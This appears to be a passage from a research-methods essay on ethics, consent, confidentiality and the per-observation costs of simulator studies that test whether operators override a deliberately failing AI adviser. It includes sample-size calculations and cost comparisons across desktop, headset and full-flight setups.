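Participants in both virtual Milgram experiments were recruited at universities and could leave without consequences. Slater and colleagues contrast this with the military, where refusing an order has consequences. An employee whose manager supports a study is freer to refuse than a soldier, but less free than those participants. Outside researchers should therefore do the recruiting, offer other paid work to employees who decline, and never tell managers which employees took part.

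In a small team, managers may find out who did not take part even if researchers keep this confidential. Selecting participants at random partly hides who refused. Suppose researchers invite 40 operators, 30 agree, and the researchers randomly choose 20 of those 30 to test. Of the 20 who do not take part, 10 refused and 10 were willing but not chosen, so a manager cannot tell whether a particular person refused.

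Records of mistakes could do more damage. After a real accident, an old recording of an operator looking away from a virtual road could be used against them, even if it has little to do with what happened. The researchers, not the employer, should hold the data. They can keep the list linking names to recordings for two weeks, so that participants can withdraw their data, and then destroy the list. The employer would get only group results, with no breakdowns for small teams. Researchers should find out beforehand whether a regulator or court could demand the recordings, and should not promise more confidentiality than the law allows.

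These protections conflict with some useful research. Researchers need a list of names to follow the same operators for months, and they may find a serious problem that the company needs to fix. They can agree in advance to report dangerous features of the system, such as a stop button that people cannot find, without saying who had trouble with them.

A company might use the same simulation to train staff. Slater notes that the Declaration of Helsinki does not bind commercial activity, so employees in training may lack the protections that research participants have. Companies could adopt the same rules voluntarily, and should at least tell staff whether their results can affect their jobs.

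A staged failure may also change how operators treat the real system. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students checked an aid more often if it had made an early mistake. In *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, one virtual experience made people less likely to conform in a later virtual Milgram scenario. Neither study followed people back to work, but one operator might well become too suspicious of a sound AI, and another might start to treat real alarms as tests.

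Before their next shift, operators should learn which failures were staged and how often the real system makes such errors. They may then tell colleagues who have not yet taken part, so researchers can test everyone within a few days and ask people to keep the details to themselves. Researchers can wait until the study ends to explain their hypotheses, but they cannot wait to disclose that a failure was staged. If they later check whether operators override the real AI more often, they should compare group totals and not examine individual records.

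Unannounced drills on the real system need a different kind of consent, because asking someone on the day would reveal the drill. Staff could agree once a year to a small number of harmless drills, with the right to opt out privately at any time. The researcher should tell the operator it was a drill as soon as the operator responds or runs out of time. Operators also need a clear instruction to treat every alarm as real, and a guarantee that nobody will punish them for stopping a system that turns out to be working.

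## What a usable observation costs

Researchers often call virtual experiments cheap without saying what they spent. Of the 34 articles covered by *Virtual reality in simulation-based emergency skills training*, a systematic review, only three gave detailed costs, although authors throughout called virtual reality cost-effective. *Virtual Reality Simulation for Disaster Preparedness Training in Hospitals*, another review, covers 12 studies, two of which dealt with cost. Schwab, Franke and Koch (2026), in *Enhancing Usability in Crisis Management Training*, also call virtual reality cost-effective. They tested a virtual crisis room on 15 employees and reported that system crashes lengthened the sessions, but they gave no costs.

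For research, the figure that matters is the cost of each usable observation, meaning one person who met the staged failure as planned, on working equipment, and left a full record of the response:

cost per usable observation = (F + N × v) / U

F is the fixed cost of building the scenario and buying equipment, N is the number of people recruited, v is the cost per person in pay, staff time and simulator hire, and U is the number of usable observations.

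### What training studies have measured

The most useful comparison comes from *Comparative Cost of Virtual Reality Training and Live Exercises* (Farra, Gneuhs and colleagues, 2019), which weighs the cost of a virtual exercise in hospital evacuation for neonatal intensive care workers against that of a similar live drill using mannequins.

| | Live drill | Virtual exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $18,617.54 per exercise | $106,951.14 |
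| Cost per participant at first | $229.79 | $327.78 |
| Cost per participant over three years | $229.79 | $115.43 |

Dividing each total by the initial cost per participant gives about 81 people for the live drill and 326 for the virtual exercise. If the virtual exercise's whole cost was fixed, it would have cost about $1,320 per person with 81 people, and it would have needed about 465 people to match the live drill's cost per person.

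Farra and colleagues calculated the cost of training, where a hospital can use one scenario for years and workers get more practice by repeating it. In research, however, an unexpected failure surprises each operator only once, so an experimenter needs new people each time, and usually a changed scenario for each new question.

Other comparisons vary widely. The review of emergency training cites Mills and colleagues, who put a half-day course on mass-casualty incidents at $712 in virtual reality and $9,414 in person, excluding existing infrastructure. *Virtual Reality for Health Professions Education* describes a project to help nurses find their way around a new hospital. The virtual building cost $220,000 to develop and $201,000 to use, while paper floor plans cost $40,000 to develop and $530,000 to use. The virtual version saved money because staff spent less time practising. An experimenter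 who needs people to supervise an AI for two hours before it fails cannot save time this way.

In *Use of virtual reality compared to the role-playing methodology*, a trial of life-support training, virtual reality cost €41.60 per student and role-play cost €32.50. The software licence accounted for €28.50 of the virtual reality cost.

### Building the scenario

*Virtual reality simulation for nursing education* reports that a single scenario took 664 hours and cost $35,560. Writing and reviewing the script took 160 hours, developing the software took another 160, and testing it took 160 more. Filming, rehearsals and administration took the rest. According to the emergency training review, fully immersive cases cost $20,000 to $100,000 each to develop, while another team spent only $7,000 by relying mainly on 360-degree video. Video is a poor choice for studying overrides, because the scene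 has to change when the operator presses stop.

Participants in the pilot test of a staged failure also add to the cost, but not to the number of usable observations.

### Why crowds are cheap to observe

Moussaïd and colleagues paid each of their 36 participants at most 50 Swiss francs, so the whole session cost at most 1,800 francs in pay. Even if all of that is counted toward the corridor task, each of the 561 passings cost at most 3.21 francs. If each participant had instead faced one surprise AI failure, the session would have produced 36 observations at up to 50 francs each.

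The passings also contain less information than their number suggests, because each person took part in about 31 of them. If K people each provide m measurements, and two measurements from the same person have a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent measurements is

K × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 36 people, 31 measurements each and an invented correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,116 / 10, or about 112. If each person always did the same thing (r = 1), it would be 36. Even these numbers are too high, because the formula ignores that each passing involved two people who influenced each other.

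### How many people one comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a deadline lowers the share of operators who override a failing AI from 50 to 30 per cent. Each operator faces one failure, either with a deadline or without. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

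where p₁ and p₂ are the two override rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.5 and 0.3, n is 93, so the study needs 186 usable observations. A fall from 50 to 40 per cent would take 388 people in each group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample.

The researcher also has to recruit people whose data will be lost. In the 2022 ViRTRAS experiment, 17 of the 82 people who came to the laboratory did not make it into the analysis. At that rate, 186 usable observations require

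186 / (65/82) ≈ 235 recruits

Headset faults caused five of the 17 exclusions, and seven more people were excluded because they could not do the task properly. A study of overrides should keep the three who never checked the aid, which would reduce the number of recruits needed to 225.

If the study cost as much as Farra and colleagues' virtual exercise and recruited 235 people, each usable observation would cost $575.

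Researchers need fewer people if they measure something on a scale. If the share of necessary readings that people check has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 63 people per group. Researchers can record checking throughout the session, before the failure happens, but checking does not show whether the operator would have stopped the AI.

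Small samples are tempting when everyone does the same thing, as in the mock fire, where all 26 participants followed the robot. The lower end of the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is the rate L at which 26 out of 26 would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

L²⁶ = 0.025, so L ≈ 0.87

The result therefore cannot quite rule out that one person in eight would refuse to follow the robot. The researchers would have needed 72 people, all following the robot, to raise the lower limit to 95 per cent.

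### Full-scope simulators and professionals' time

Full-scope simulators cost far more to buy than headsets. A full-flight simulator, a moving replica of a particular aircraft's cockpit, costs €12 million to €15 million, and one for a Boeing 787 costs about $25 million, according to Halldale's *Flight Training Devices* (2025). Nuclear Engineering International reported that an old order for the Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia, worth about $13.7 million, covered a full-scope simulator and a second one with virtual panels instead of physical ones.

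Research facilities can also overrun their budgets. A US government audit, *Development of the National Advanced Driving Simulator Resulted in Substantial Cost Increase* (2001), found that the simulator's cost had grown from $36.5 million to $80.8 million. By contrast, a custom-built driving simulator with five wraparound screens at Volpe, a US transport research centre, cost $250,000.

Most researchers would rent a flight simulator. GAO's *Flight Simulators* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counts 1,181 simulators approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at the end of 2025, held by about 60 organisations. Halldale puts the price of training on the most advanced kind at $300 to $2,000 an hour. But the FAA re-evaluates simulators after significant changes, including software revisions, so an owner may be reluctant to let a researcher install an experimental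 AI adviser.

The FAA considers simulators more cost-effective than aircraft for training, partly because pilots can practise many scenarios in a session. A researcher who needs a failure to be unexpected loses most of this advantage.

Control-room software is much cheaper. For a pressurised-water reactor simulator, Tennessee Tech's *PWR Control Room Simulator* (2025) lists two suppliers' quotes, $97,403 and $232,500 over five years. In 2010, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed to pay $365,257.63 for a desktop simulator for human-performance research, including documentation and training. The people who design and run experiments can cost more than the simulator. The NRC later gave the University of Central Florida a five-year, $1.3 million contract to create a test facility and to develop and evaluate scenarios, according to the university's *IST to create human performance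 test facility for Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

Professional operators' time is expensive too. BLS, the US labour statistics agency, has put the average wage of nuclear reactor operators at $122,830 a year, or about $59 an hour over the 2,080-hour working year used in its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). BLS wage figures exclude overtime, shift pay and benefits, so the cost to an employer is higher.

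Studying crews multiplies this cost. If three operators work together and the researcher records whether the crew overrides the AI, all three provide one observation. A four-hour session then costs about $709 in wages, and the comparison that needed 186 people now needs 186 crews, or 558 licensed operators. A large project could afford their wages of about $132,000, but few researchers could get that many operators released from work.

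### One study in three versions

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two displays for an AI that advises pilots on engine faults. Each pilot flies a three-hour session in which the AI gives wrong advice once, and the study needs 186 usable observations. The figures below are invented, but the scenario and simulator hire costs are within or close to the ranges above. Pilots cost $100 an hour and researchers $50.

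| | Desktop screen | Headset | Full-flight simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and testing the scenario | $40,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Equipment | $5,000 | $15,000 | Hired at $1,000 an hour |
| Cost per recruit | $450 | $450 | $3,450 |
| Recruits needed | 204 | 225 | 204 |
| Total | $136,800 | $216,250 | $743,800 |
| Cost per usable observation | $735 | $1,163 | $3,999 |

The headset version has the same participant losses as the ViRTRAS experiment, except that it keeps people who never check. The other two versions lose only people who cannot do the task. An observation in the full-flight simulator would cost about $1,700 at Halldale's lowest hourly rate and about $7,300 at its highest.

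Replacing the pilots with volunteers at $20 an hour would cut the cost of a desktop observation by more than a third, to $472. In the full-flight simulator it would save only 7 per cent, so a researcher who has paid for the simulator should nearly always use professional pilots.

Longer sessions widen the cost gap between the desktop and full-flight simulator versions. To let complacency develop, each extra hour of uneventful flying costs $150 per pilot at a desktop and $1,150 in the simulator. Eight more hours would add $1,200 per pilot at a desktop and $9,200 in the simulator.

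The cheapest observation is not always the best value. Suppose the true override rate is 40 per cent, but pilots at a desktop override ten percentage points more often than they would in a cockpit. The desktop estimate will then be about ten points too high however many pilots take part. In an unbiased simulator, the typical error from chance alone is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / n)

which is ten points when n is 24. Getting 24 usable observations in the full-flight simulator would take about 27 recruits and $133,150, slightly less than the whole desktop study. A researcher who wants to know how often pilots override the AI would therefore do about as well with 24 pilots in the expensive simulator, provided that it is itself unbiased. Pilots who treat every simulator session as a test may make it biased too.

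If a researcher is comparing two displays and the desktop raises the override rate by ten points with both, the error cancels out when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other. The 186 desktop observations can then be enough to detect a fall from 50 to 30 per cent, which a study of 24 pilots in the full-flight simulator would usually miss.

### When a screen gives the same answer

A desktop task suits jobs that people already do at a screen. It is also more likely to produce the same results as a more expensive setup when the response is a choice, such as accepting or rejecting advice, rather than a physical movement. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone task, for example, people deferred to a plain text box almost as often as to a talking humanoid, so an expensive robot would have added little to an experiment on how often people defer.

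Participants in ViRTRAS checked more readings when they faced a 70-metre drop, and a picture of a ramp on a laptop might not have the same effect. A researcher studying how people respond to danger should pay for the headset unless a pilot test shows that a screen makes them feel enough at risk to change their behaviour.

Showing that a desktop is an adequate substitute for a headset can cost more than the desktop saves. To show that override rates of around 40 per cent differ by less than ten points between the two, a researcher would need about 410 usable observations from each, which would cost about $585,000 at the prices in the example. Using the desktop saves about $79,000 per study, so it would take eight studies to recover that cost. Running the same test on how much people check, with a standard deviation of 20 points and the same margin, would take about 70 people in each version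 and cost about $233,000, which three studies would recover. A team planning a single experiment would do better to run it in the headset.

The NRC planned to test many non-operators, who cost less than operators, on various combinations of scenarios and technologies, then give a few real operators only the scenarios that had caused errors. It would do this without first proving that the two groups were equivalent. The plan makes good use of operators' limited time, but it could miss errors that come from professional habits, such as trusting a familiar indicator that the AI has misread. Giving the operators one or two scenarios that the non-operators handled well would be a way to look for such errors without taking much more of the operators' time.
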